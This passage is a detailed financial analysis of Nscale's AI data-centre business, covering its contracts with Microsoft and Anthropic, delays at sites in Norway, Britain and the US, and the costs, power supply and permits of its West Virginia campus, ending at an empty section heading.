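OpenAI pulled out of both the Norwegian and British projects in April 2026, according to 李. Todorova, writing for Leverage Shares, which sells investment products, described the British project as paused. She said OpenAI's reasons were high energy costs and uncertain regulation in the UK. OpenAI could in principle return from a pause, but Google was planning to replace it in Britain. Microsoft took over from OpenAI in Norway.

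Contracted demand is not necessarily guaranteed, as Todorova concluded, but the British project is weak evidence for this because Nscale and OpenAI may never have turned their announcement into a binding contract. The two projects do show that Nscale could find other customers quickly. Within about five months of OpenAI's exit, one site had a new tenant and the other had a candidate, both richer than OpenAI. In West Virginia, Anthropic also took the capacity that Microsoft had left. But AI developers were short of chips at the time, and Nscale might struggle to repeat this in a weaker market.

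### Can Microsoft and Anthropic pay?

The usual argument that the contracts are safe is that the customers are large, and Microsoft is large enough to pay. Its $43.8 billion in contracted payments runs to 2033, an average of roughly $6 billion a year, and it made a net profit of more than $100 billion in its financial year to June 2025. It could pay Nscale in full even if it had no use for any of the chips.

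Anthropic is harder to judge because it has made so many similar promises. The table shows five of its largest commitments for computing power.

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | not by leaving the capacity unused |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | not by leaving the capacity unused |
| SpaceX | nearly $45 billion | after 90 days' notice |
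| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | not by leaving the capacity unused |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | if Nscale lacks financing, is late or provides poor service |

Sean (2026) gives the amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and notes that even these payments fall due only as the suppliers hand over capacity. Under the terms reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. Nscale's contract has almost the same headline value but is much harder to leave once the service is running. Until then, the contract depends on Nscale's own performance.

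Anthropic has also signed for $50 billion with Fluidstack, another builder of AI data centres. Verdict, a business news site, lists a further $10 billion with Volta for capacity in Norway and $5 billion with the chip maker AMD.

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in its amended prospectus of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Two weeks earlier, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) had reported a much lower figure from the original prospectus. The two figures may not count the same things, but Anthropic was clearly still adding commitments. If the $900.9 billion includes the whole Nscale deal, Nscale accounts for about 5% of it.

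Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Verdict reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was running at an estimated $47 billion a year, and that the company was projecting $190 billion to $200 billion by 2028. The $70.7 billion is more than a year of sales at the August rate, though sales have probably risen since. If the projection holds, an average year's obligations would take up a little over half of revenue by 2028, and Nscale's $7.4 billion would take up about 4%. Anthropic can easily afford to pay Nscale if it grows as planned, but if it doesn't, Nscale will be competing for payment with much larger suppliers.

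The growth is not secured by contract. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would reduce its margins while its bills would continue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The Norwegian news site that published Resvoll's article also put Anthropic's loss for the first half of 2026 at 750 billion kroner, about $75 billion. That is more than Anthropic's obligations for the whole following year, so much of it was probably an accounting charge rather than cash spent. Anthropic can also raise money by selling shares. At the $965 billion valuation it reached in May, selling 5% of the company would cover Nscale's entire contract.

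Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Its suppliers build the facilities and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. If investors came to doubt that promise, Nscale would find it harder to borrow for its West Virginia project, even if Anthropic never missed a payment.

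Microsoft and Anthropic are also not independent of each other. Anthropic owes Microsoft $44.9 billion, slightly more than the value of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Microsoft would have a weaker tenant in its own data centres and less reason to rent more capacity from others. Microsoft would still owe Nscale for everything already running, but it would be less likely to take up the Texas option or tolerate delays at a site.

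### If Nscale is late

The customers' wealth protects Nscale against unpaid bills, but it doesn't stop them from using a termination clause. Anthropic would also be in a strong position to negotiate, because it provides 43% of Nscale's contracted revenue, while Nscale provides about a twentieth of the capacity that Anthropic has committed to buy. According to Forlini, Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, which would eventually give it another alternative.

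Anthropic has good reasons to wait for a late building. Forlini reported that Anthropic's success depends on access to computing power, and 460 MW of new chips would be hard to replace at short notice. If the building were three months from opening, Anthropic would probably stay, because a new supplier starting from an empty site would take far longer. It would have more reason to stay if rents had risen since August 2026, because it would keep the old price.

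Falling rents would give Anthropic more reason to leave. If Nscale missed its deadline and the market rate for similar chips had dropped by 20%, Anthropic could save about $1.5 billion a year by renting elsewhere, or $8.9 billion over six years. It might not have to move, since threatening to leave could be enough to get most of that as a discount. Nscale would have little choice but to agree, because it would be paying interest on a nearly finished building and any replacement tenant would also offer the lower market price.

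Anthropic's right to terminate is therefore most valuable if chips become cheaper, which is also when using it would hurt Nscale most. Nscale replaced OpenAI easily because other companies wanted the same capacity. Anthropic would be harder to replace once chips were cheaper, and Nscale would need a new customer for a building that costs tens of billions of dollars to complete.

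## How much of the promised capacity is running?

By mid-November 2026, Nscale was running about 50,000 GPUs, or 11% of the 461,000 it had running or under contract. That was double the roughly 25,000 it was running at the end of August, and its active sites had increased from five to seven, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian trade report on the amended filing.

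The five sites in August had a combined 55 MW, or about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. That is more than the 1.6 kilowatts at Sines, possibly because the total includes space Nscale had not yet filled. Nscale hasn't disclosed the combined power of the seven sites, but at the August ratio 50,000 GPUs would need about 110 MW.

The 11% of chips that are running account for only 6% of contracted revenue. Nscale's active contracts are worth $128,000 per running GPU, while the contracts that hadn't started are worth about $242,000 for each of the other 411,000 GPUs. Part of the difference comes from the higher rent for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, and the rest is probably because some of the later contracts are longer.

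Nscale seems to count contracts as active roughly as it delivers the capacity, which makes the growth in active contracts more believable. The 25,000 GPUs it added in the autumn came with $3.8 billion of newly active contracts, or $152,000 per GPU. Press reports put Microsoft's 2025 orders at about $120,000 per GPU, which isn't far below that. If Nscale counted a whole contract as active as soon as the first chips went live, the amount per new GPU would probably be much higher.

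### Active, contracted and potential power

At the end of August, Nscale had 55 MW of active power, which supplies data halls that are already running. That is 4% of the 1.37 GW of active and contracted power it reported in November, and about half a percent of its reported potential of up to 10 GW. Contracted power usually means power or space that a company has secured by agreement, even if the hall doesn't exist yet. Potential power is what the company thinks its land and grid applications could eventually support.

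The 831 MW in the August press reports was probably an earlier total for active and contracted power. Adding Anthropic's 460 MW brings it to 1.29 GW, most of the November figure.

The potential figure of 10 GW is much less certain. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Nscale estimated its West Virginia campus could theoretically hold more than 8 GW, so that one site may make up most of the total. Nscale also wants to build a data centre of up to 1 GW at Hemnes in northern Norway. In June, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) reported that the queue for grid power there was already full and that other applicants would have to drop out before Nscale could get a connection.

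### Sines, Iceland and the American sites

The table lists the main sites outside West Virginia.

| Site | Customer | Planned size | Promised date | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord, Norway | not named | 30 MW | not reported | 6.4 MW running in October 2026, at least six months late |
| Narvik, Norway | Microsoft, after OpenAI left | 230 MW | end of 2026, later 2027 | under construction |
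| Sines, Portugal | Microsoft | 12,600 GPUs, then over 66,000 more | early 2026, then late 2027 | first part probably running |
| Keflavik, Iceland | not named | 15 MW | during 2026 | 7.5 MW installed by April 2026 |
| Ward County, Texas | Microsoft | about 104,000 GPUs | from the third quarter of 2026 | loan for chips closed in August 2026 |
| Madison, North Carolina | not named | 40 MW | during 2026 | loan for refit and chips closed in August 2026 |
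| Loughton, England | Microsoft, until October 2026 | 50 MW | end of 2026, later 2027 | no grid power until the 2030s |

Four of these sites come from the deal with Microsoft that Nscale (2025) announced in October 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nscale would start building in Sines in early 2026 and in Texas in the third quarter of 2026, but National Technology reported that the first chips would be delivered on those dates. If SiliconANGLE was right, Nscale could meet its Texas date without having any GPUs there.

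Nscale had five sites running in August: Sines, Glomfjord, rented space in Keflavik (Iceland), and data centres in Stavanger and Oslo that it lists as run by partners. Sines was probably the largest. If it had all 12,600 of its first GPUs, Keflavik had its planned 4,600, and Glomfjord had about 4,000 (based on its 6.4 MW and the ratio of GPUs to power at Sines), the three would have held about 21,000 of the 25,000 GPUs. This breakdown is an estimate, but it fits the total well.

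The second stage at Sines is much bigger. The Next Web reported that Nscale is to install more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs for Microsoft at a site with permits for 1.2 GW, and that it announced €695 million of accompanying infrastructure investment. That is about €10,500 per GPU, far too little to buy the chips, so the money is presumably for buildings, power and cooling.

These GPUs and the 30,000 that Microsoft added at Narvik may also explain why Nscale values its Microsoft agreements at almost $20 billion more than the largest press estimate from 2025. The 96,000 extra chips would each need to bring in a little over $200,000 to account for the difference, which is plausible for Rubin chips.

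Nscale leases 15 MW at Keflavik from the data centre operator Verne. The two companies installed the first 7.5 MW in three months, according to *Nscale and Verne complete first phase of AI GPU deployment in Iceland*, a trade press story reposted on techandbusinessorg.vercel.app. The delivery included 64 liquid-cooled cabinets of 72 GB300 chips each, or about 4,600 chips, the number Nscale had planned for the whole year.

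Ward County is the largest of the sites in the table that Nscale is preparing to fill with chips. Nscale (2026) announced that the loan that closed on 31 August is for equipment with an IT load (the power the computers use, excluding cooling) of about 275 MW. The 104,000 GB300 chips in the original plan would draw only about 166 MW at the Sines ratio. Nscale now also plans to use Rubin chips, which each draw more power, and it may be installing more chips than it first announced. Since Nscale was still arranging the money for these chips at the end of August, large deliveries probably began in the autumn at the earliest.

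Madison is a smaller colocation site of 96 acres. Nscale has secured 99 MW there from the utility Duke Energy but plans to use only 40 MW at first. Part of the August loan is for refitting the site, so Nscale still had building work to do in August. At the Sines ratio, 40 MW would support about 25,000 GPUs, so Madison could account for all of the autumn's increase if all 40 MW were in use. But ServerNews didn't name the two sites that opened, and Madison is only one of the candidates.

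### The delay at Glomfjord

In October 2026, only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW AI data centre was running at Glomfjord in northern Norway, a site Nscale has presented as a flagship. The project was at least six months behind schedule, according to *Major Data Center Developer Rents Floating Prison Barge* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Datacenter Forum once described the site as operating at 30 MW of hydroelectric power and expanding to 60 MW, but given how little of the data centre was running, that 30 MW was probably the site's power supply or its older equipment.

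Bloomberg attributed most of the delay to costly and avoidable mistakes. The cooling system leaked badly, and there was a large electrical fire. Workers complained to Bloomberg about extremely long shifts without proper training or safety procedures. The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority found that some of Nscale's personnel records gave only a worker's first name.

ServerNews relayed a milder account from an unnamed source in a separate report in October. The fire broke out in December 2025 and destroyed switchgear, the equipment that distributes electricity around the site. Temporary generators kept the cooling running, so the fire caused no serious delay. The leaks took a few weeks to fix, and the cooling system had been fully installed for more than three months. The customer's service was not interrupted. Nscale had warned the customer that the project would be late, and it paid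 no penalties.

If that account is right, the problems did less damage than the headlines suggested, but they don't add up to a six-month delay. The fire caused little delay, and the repairs took a few weeks. Restrictions from local authorities, which ServerNews also mentioned, may have caused some of the rest. A shortage of workers probably caused more, judging by Nscale's response. It is reportedly looking for hundreds of extra workers and has rented the Kalmar, a 500-bed barge that was once a detention centre for migrants, because most of the village's hotel rooms were already booked.

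A shortage of workers is a bigger concern for the later sites than a fire, because Nscale needs far more workers to build its larger campuses. In its prospectus, Nscale listed construction delays, accidents on building sites and refused permits among the risks to its business.

The missing 23.6 MW at Glomfjord would power about 10,700 GPUs at Nscale's August ratio of GPUs to megawatts. At $3 an hour each, roughly what Nscale earned per running GPU in the third quarter, they would bring in about $140 million in six months, as much as Nscale's revenue for the first half of 2026. Nscale should collect this revenue later unless the contract has a fixed end date, but even a delay at a small site matters for a company of its current size.

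### Narvik

Nscale's plans for Narvik have changed more than those for any other site still going ahead. They began as Stargate Norway, in which Nscale, Aker and OpenAI aimed to have 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, according to BusinessCloud. Microsoft ordered 52,000 GPUs in September 2025. In April 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would also take more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs, for delivery in 2027. By June, OpenAI had left the project and the first data centre was due to be ready in 2027, so the original target for the end of 2026 no longer applied.

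Published figures for the campus's size differ because they measure different things. The electricity grid has reserved 230 MW for it, which could rise to 290 MW, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). Nscale borrowed money in August for one part of the campus, a 108 MW data centre, according to its law firm in Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) estimates the power for the computers alone at 92 MW. Cooling and electrical losses would plausibly account for most of the 16 MW difference between the last two figures.

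Epoch AI, a research organisation, based its estimate on satellite images, company statements and other evidence. In August it classed the site as under construction and projected that it would have the 92 MW in the fourth quarter of 2026. At the Sines ratio of chips to power, this would be enough for about 57,000 GB300 chips, close to Microsoft's first order. The projection was more optimistic than Nscale's own people had been in June. Both dates could be right if the building is nearly finished at the end of the year and Microsoft accepts the chips in 2027.

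Nscale also started building at Narvik without a required study of how the site's waste heat could be used, the Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate found. Norwegian law requires such a study for any data centre of more than 2 MW, and it must be approved before work starts. The directorate raised the problem with Nscale in the summer, and in September gave the company until 15 November to deliver the study or risk a fine. A director at the agency called the omission serious and a breach of the energy act. It probably won't delay the site much, because a missing study is much easier to fix than a missing grid connection. But the mistake was avoidable, like the ones Bloomberg described at Glomfjord.

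### How Nscale lost Microsoft at Loughton

Nscale's first data centre in Britain was to be in Loughton, Essex. According to Capacity Media's *Nscale to invest £2bn in UK data centres for AI computing expansion*, the site was originally due to open in the fourth quarter of 2026 with 50 MW, could later grow to 90 MW and would house up to 45,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

Microsoft joined the Loughton project in September 2025 and was to fund the supercomputer there from the $30 billion it planned to invest in the UK by 2028. The plan was now for 23,040 of the newer GB300 chips, still with 50 MW at first. This is fewer than the about 31,000 implied by Nscale's rounded total for all its Microsoft sites. At $120,000 per GPU, Microsoft's contract for Loughton would have been worth about $2.8 billion.

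The site was due to get power by the end of 2026, and in March 2026 Computer Weekly still reported that it would open in the fourth quarter. By July, Nscale had moved the opening to 2027. It was in talks with Bloom, a fuel cell maker, about generating power on site because the grid connection would be late. Further delays could expose Nscale to penalties if it had promised capacity by fixed dates, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*, which cited the Telegraph.

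The Telegraph reported on 18 October that Microsoft had pulled out of the Loughton data centre, and that Nscale had been told not to expect grid power until the 2030s. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) says the BBC also understood that Microsoft had ended its involvement. Microsoft declined to comment, and *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) notes that the Telegraph gave no reason for the decision. The power delay is the obvious explanation, because Microsoft planned to spend its $30 billion by 2028 and the GB300 chips would be several generations old by the 2030s.

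Loughton was competing for power with many other projects. Offers of grid connections to big electricity users in Britain rose from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, and data centres accounted for at least 80 GW of this, according to the energy regulator, Ofgem. It suspects many of the projects are speculative. In July 2026 it proposed that large data centres pay a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept an offer, refundable once they are connected. For a 50 MW site, the fee would be about £12 million to £36 million. If it persuades enough speculative projects to leave the queue, sites such as Loughton might get power sooner.

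Nscale replied that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources there and at other sites in the UK. It described its relationship with Microsoft as "strong and long-term" and said that "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue has no impact on our other contracts." That is true of the grid itself, since a power shortage around London can't delay a building in Texas or Norway. Wheatley also wrote that the other Microsoft projects were still believed to be on track.

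In early November, however, *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) reported that Microsoft had decided not to use its option to expand in Texas. An option isn't a commitment, so Nscale's statement about its contracts still stands, but Nscale can't count on Microsoft for the extra 700 MW.

On-site power could still save the Loughton project, but Nscale would also need a new customer for it. OpenAI has paused its British project with Nscale and will resume it only under the "right conditions", according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Within about six months, Nscale has lost the first customer for each of its two large British projects, at least for now.

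It isn't clear whether the $105.8 billion total in the November filing still includes Loughton, which ServerNews didn't mention in its summary of the filing. Contracted revenue rose by $2.4 billion between the two filings, while the number of GPUs stayed at 461,000. If Nscale had removed Loughton's $2.8 billion and 23,040 GPUs, it must have signed about $5.2 billion of other contracts for almost the same number of chips in ten weeks. Microsoft could have moved its order to newer chips at another site, but it seems more likely that Loughton was still in the total or had never been in it. The contract figures could date from before Microsoft's exit, or Nscale, which knew about the grid problem by July, may have left the site out from the start. Loughton would be less than 3% of the total.

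### Can Nscale keep up the autumn's pace?

The doubling of running GPUs is the best evidence so far that Nscale can deliver. The company obtained, connected and started running 25,000 chips in two and a half months, which many smaller competitors couldn't do, while it was dealing with Glomfjord and losing Loughton. The rise in active contracts supports the reported doubling.

But much of Nscale's experience comes from buildings that other companies had already built. Four of its five sites in September were colocation sites, and the quick installation in Iceland was in a rented hall. At Glomfjord, where Nscale was responsible for construction, about a fifth of the planned capacity was running after a delay of at least six months. ServerNews reports that colocation makes up only 165 MW of Nscale's 1.37 GW, or 12%, and that the company's own sites make up about 1 GW, which is probably rounded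 down. So most of the remaining GPUs will go into Nscale's own sites, which it has less experience with and which are much larger than Glomfjord. The planned IT load at Ward County is about nine times Glomfjord's 30 MW.

If Nscale kept installing GPUs at its autumn pace, it would have all 461,000 running in early 2030. To finish by the end of 2028, it would need to go about one and a half times as fast. This seems achievable if the halls are ready, because a large campus can take tens of thousands of chips within months of opening. Ward County and Narvik together should hold about 186,000 GPUs, nearly four times as many as Nscale was running in November. To fill both by the end of 2027, it would have to install chips about a third faster than in the autumn, or slightly less than that if some are already there. A six-month delay at both sites, like the one at Glomfjord, would push much of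 that work into 2028, when Nscale also expects to be filling its first building for Anthropic.

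## What would it take to build the West Virginia campus?

Anthropic's building will stand north of Point Pleasant, in Mason County, West Virginia, on a site that Nscale calls the Monarch Compute Campus. The building's planned capacity is 460 MW, more than eight times the combined capacity of all the sites Nscale was running in August 2026, and 43% of the company's contracted revenue depends on it. Nscale has promised the first chips for late 2027. In early December 2026 it was working on the site, but it apparently still had no air permit for the power plant, and it had not yet raised most of the money.

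### The site and its buildings

In March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIP), which owned the campus. AIP was only seven weeks old, according to The Information. Its backers were Fidelis New Energy, which had spent three years developing the site, and the investment firm 8090 Industries. 8090 had also just co-led Nscale's Series C, so it had an interest in both the buyer and the seller. The price therefore deserves more scrutiny than one agreed between unrelated parties, though the overlap doesn't make the purchase a bad one.

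The site covers up to 2,250 acres. Nscale plans three H-shaped buildings in the first phase, one of them on the runway of the old county airport. The company originally put their combined capacity at 1.35 GW and now puts it at 1.38 GW, exactly three times Anthropic's 460 MW. In April, Nscale's head of power still had no timetable for the second phase of its planned expansion towards 8 GW.

### Power without a grid connection

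A data centre normally gets its electricity from a utility, which first has to check that its lines and power stations can handle the load and often has to build more. This can take years, as Nscale found at Loughton. At Monarch, Nscale plans to avoid the wait by burning gas on site to power the campus independently of the grid. West Virginia made this easier in 2025 with a law that puts very large data centres in special districts under state control, where local governments can do little to stop them. The Information reported that the law also changed an earlier rule requiring such districts to use renewable energy.

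To make its own power, Nscale needs a power station, and the large equipment for one also has a waiting list of several years. Nscale plans instead to link hundreds of small Caterpillar engines, of a type already common on oil rigs. Nscale (2026) said in March that it would have 2 GW of them running by the first half of 2028.

*Point Pleasant data center* (Ross, 2026) describes the layout in the permit application of 20 April. Each building has four wings, each with its own 72 engines. At 2.5 MW per engine, that comes to 180 MW per wing, 720 MW per building and 2.16 GW for all 864 engines. Another 120 engines, nearly all diesel, are for emergency power, fire pumps and similar uses. Because each wing has its own power supply, Nscale could in principle open the first wing while still installing the engines for the others. At Anthropic's full price, one wing would bring in almost $1.9 billion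 a year.

An off-grid site also needs spare engines, since it can't draw on the grid when some of them break down. Nscale's power chief, Dan Shapiro, said that cooling uses about 30% of a data centre's electricity (Ross, 2026, *Construction ‘weeks away,’ Mason County data center operational in early 2027*). If Anthropic's 460 MW is for the computers alone, the building would need about 660 MW, leaving roughly 25 of its 288 engines spare. If the 460 MW includes cooling, about 100 would be spare. The number of spares matters because Anthropic can leave if the service is down too often.

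Small engines turn only about 40% of the energy in gas into electricity, compared with around 60% for the best large gas plants. But fuel is a minor cost here. At an assumed gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, a building that draws 660 MW would burn about $200 million of gas a year. One month of Anthropic's rent, about $620 million, would cover three years of gas. Nscale can therefore afford the extra fuel if using small engines opens the building a few months sooner.

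The gas is to come from two nearby pipelines, which Nscale still has to connect to the site. In June the state was reviewing a construction permit for the connecting pipes, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026).

Nscale also needs an air permit, because hundreds of gas engines in one place produce a lot of pollution. According to the state's preliminary review, the plant could emit about 619 tons of hazardous pollutants a year, including 299 tons of formaldehyde, which forms when gas burns incompletely (Meadows, 2026, *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has listed Monarch among the country's largest potential data centre polluters. Meadows, a commentator who favours the project, objects that these are potential emissions, and that actual emissions will depend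 on how Nscale runs the plant. That is a fair point about pollution, but the state has to decide on the permit before it has any operating data.

### From Microsoft to Anthropic

Nscale announced its purchase of the site together with a letter of intent from Microsoft for the full 1.35 GW. *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, by the newsletter measuredai, compared the letter to an option because Microsoft could take the capacity or decline it, while Nscale and its backers carried the construction risk.

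Microsoft withdrew over the summer. A person familiar with the matter told Capelouto (2026, *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*) that the company was reviewing its data centres and how many of them should generate power on site. If that is right, the gas engines that let Nscale build quickly may also have led its first tenant to withdraw. A local campaigner had warned in May that the project could set back Microsoft's climate goals.

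Google was also in talks about the site. The same person said those talks failed because of a Google review of its computing needs and spending. Google's investment in data centres had more than doubled, it had spent more cash in the latest quarter than it took in, and it prefers to develop its most advanced AI on its own equipment. This account of why the talks failed comes from one unnamed person, and neither company publicly confirmed it.

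EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026) notes that the $44.6 billion is spread over four contracts. Anthropic signed in August for the first building only. Nscale gave up a possible tenant for three buildings and gained a contracted tenant for one. Lenders should prefer that, but it left about 920 MW of the first phase without a customer.

### The talks about a second building

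On 19 October, Bloomberg reported that Nscale was in talks to rent Anthropic a second building at Monarch for roughly $45 billion, according to Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026). Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026), reported the same from its own source, so the talks very probably took place.

They had not led to a contract by 12 November. The amended filing of that date showed Nscale's contracted revenue only $2.4 billion higher than at the end of August, and Dina reported that the filing still valued the Anthropic deal at up to about $44.6 billion. A Chinese report from December on the delayed listing also gave $44.6 billion.

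A second contract would raise Nscale's total to about $151 billion, but Nscale would also have to find tens of billions of dollars for another building before it had opened the first. Anthropic has little reason to hurry, because few other customers could take 460 MW at once and it can watch how the first building progresses. But if it waits too long, it could lose the space to Google or Microsoft, which both wanted Monarch at some point in 2026.

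### What the campus costs

Published estimates run from $20 billion to $71 billion, mainly because they cover different things.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Amount | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale's website, earlier version | first phase, probably without chips | over $20 billion | $15 million |
| Nscale's website, later version | first phase, probably with chips | over $69 billion | $50 million |
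| Planning documents | three buildings, power plant and chips | about $71 billion | $53 million |
| Planning documents, chips only | chips for three buildings | $47 billion | $35 million |
| Amended prospectus | Anthropic's capacity, probably one building | at least $30 billion more | $65 million |

The Next Web reported the figures from planning documents. Excluding the chips, they come to $24 billion for the buildings and the power plant. This is close to the "more than $20 billion" in the earlier version of Nscale's *AI DATA CENTER* page, so the increase to $69 billion in the later version probably reflects a wider definition more than rising costs. The Information's rule of thumb of more than $50 billion per gigawatt of Nvidia-powered servers also gives a total of about $70 billion.

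Dina describes the $30 billion in the prospectus as the amount that the Anthropic campus alone still needs. It most likely covers only the one building that Anthropic has rented, along with its engines and chips, because $30 billion wouldn't pay for the chips in all three buildings.

One third of $71 billion is $23.7 billion, at least $6 billion less than the prospectus figure. Some of the gap may be early work that serves the whole campus, such as roads, drainage and gas pipes. Nscale may also have included interest during construction or a higher price for the chips. For the first building, $30 billion is the safer estimate because Nscale gave it as a minimum, months after the planning documents came out.

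### What Anthropic's rent has to cover

Anthropic's rent of up to $7.4 billion a year is about $16 million per megawatt. If the building costs $30 billion, Nscale needs four years of full rent to get that back, before paying for gas, maintenance, staff or interest. At $23.7 billion, it needs a little over three years.

The table shows the yearly return on the money invested, before interest and tax, assuming Nscale spends it all by opening day, Anthropic pays in full for six years, and the building and chips are worth nothing afterwards.

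| Cost of the first building | Running costs 15% of rent | Running costs 25% of rent |
|---|---|---|
| $23.7 billion | 15% | 11% |
| $30 billion | 7% | 3% |

Running costs of 25% of revenue match the 75% margin that Nscale showed investors across all its contracts. At that margin, if the building costs $30 billion, Nscale would have about $3.5 billion left after six years, a return of 3% a year. Borrowing the money would almost certainly cost more than that. Monarch may do better than average because its gas is cheap and Anthropic's rent per megawatt is high, but even with running costs of 15%, the return would be only 7% a year.

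The table understates the return in one way, because the building and engines should last much longer than six years. The first building's one-third share of the $24 billion for buildings and power plant is $8 billion. If that share kept its full value, the return would rise from 3% to about 9%. So if the building does cost $30 billion, most of Nscale's profit depends on what it can earn there after Anthropic's six years end.

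Microsoft's letter of intent dealt with this better because it combined several years of computing services with a long-term lease of the data centre. Nscale could have expected rent for the building after the first chips were out of date. Anthropic's contract reportedly runs for only six years. Anthropic may well renew, but Nscale would probably have to buy new chips first and accept the market rent at the time.

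### Getting the first chips running by late 2027

Nscale needs to finish only one wing of the campus by late 2027, with power, cooling and chips that Anthropic will accept. The dates in the middle column are estimates, counted back from November 2027 with three months allowed for installing and testing the chips.

| What Nscale needs | By when | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | early 2027 | favourable preliminary review, no sign of a final permit by 1 December 2026 |
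| Gas pipes | mid-2027 | state reviewing the construction permit in June 2026 |
| Engines for one wing | mid-2027 | 2 GW on order, deliveries due from late 2026 |
| One wing with cooling | August 2027 | site under construction in November 2026 |
| Nvidia's Rubin chips | from August 2027 | no promise of priority from Nvidia |
| Money | now for construction, mid-2027 for chips | at least $30 billion still to find in November 2026 |

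Nscale needs an air permit early because state rules limit what it can build without one. Once the state's Department of Environmental Protection judged the application complete, it had 90 days to decide on a draft permit, followed by 30 days of public comment. The process could have ended in August at the earliest. In December, Meadows still referred to a "proposed" plant and a preliminary review, and the campus appears on the department's *NSR Permit Applications* page, which lists current cases.

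The review found that the plant can meet the air quality rules, which makes an outright refusal unlikely. The department usually releases this kind of evaluation around the time it asks for public comments, so a final permit in early 2027 is plausible. West Virginia also has a strong financial interest in the project. Its treasurer's office estimates that Monarch and another planned data centre could bring local schools about $90 million a year. Opponents could still cause delays by appealing.

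Meanwhile, Nscale has been preparing the site, but has run into problems. On 11 July, heavy rain overwhelmed the barriers at the site's southern edge and washed muddy water onto neighbouring homes. WVDEP (2026) ordered Nscale's local subsidiary to repair the barriers. It also stopped earthworks in another part of the site, where the company had started before installing the required sediment controls. Nscale had made a similar mistake with the waste heat study at Narvik. The July order probably delayed work by weeks at most, but Nscale's tight schedule leaves little room for more stoppages.

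By 19 November, West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026) described the campus as under construction. In April, Shapiro had expected Nscale to finish construction by the end of 2026 and have about 2 GW of power early in 2027, but that is no longer possible without a permit. Nscale's official date for the first chips was late 2027 in March, when Microsoft was the intended tenant, and had not changed by August. The target for the whole first phase is less certain, because Nscale first promised it by early 2028 on its web page and later removed the date.

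The engines look like the easiest part. AIP had ordered 2 GW of them, along with batteries, before Nscale bought the company, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Huge New Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV*. If Caterpillar delivers all 864 engines at an even rate between December 2026 and June 2028, about 45 will arrive each month. At that rate, it would take under two months to deliver enough for the first wing and a little over six to deliver enough for Anthropic's whole building.

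The building is a bigger risk. It is about 15 times the size of the Glomfjord data centre, which was at least six months late. The same delay at Monarch would move the first rent to the middle of 2028. Over two and a half months in the autumn of 2026, Nscale added chips that draw roughly 55 MW. At that rate, filling the building's 460 MW would take 21 months. Nscale should go faster in one large building than across several small sites, but Anthropic's full $7.4 billion a year is unlikely to start before the second half of 2028.

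That is much later than Nscale's backers were told in March. Goldman Sachs prepared documents for the Series C that forecast revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming Nscale bought the campus. At Anthropic's price, all three buildings would bring in about $22 billion in a full year, and even in March the first chips weren't due until the end of 2027. Nscale took in about $308 million in the first nine months of 2026, so the forecast for that year was also far too high.

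The chips come last because they are the most expensive part and lose value while they sit unused. The first building's share, one third of the $47 billion in the planning documents, is nearly $16 billion. Nscale warned in its November filing that Nvidia, though a shareholder, has no obligation to give it priority or favourable prices. Nvidia would still have a good reason to deliver, since a sale of this size is worth more to it than most of its investments in customers.

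Nscale can pay for the groundwork with money it already has, but not for the chips. The $3 billion it hoped in August to raise from its share sale would cover only a tenth of the $30 billion. Most of the rest has to come from lenders, who will probably want to see the air permit first. If the permit arrives early in 2027, Nscale will have only a few months to close the loans before it has to pay for chips. Anthropic can terminate the contract if the financing fails.

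## Who is paying for the construction and the chips?

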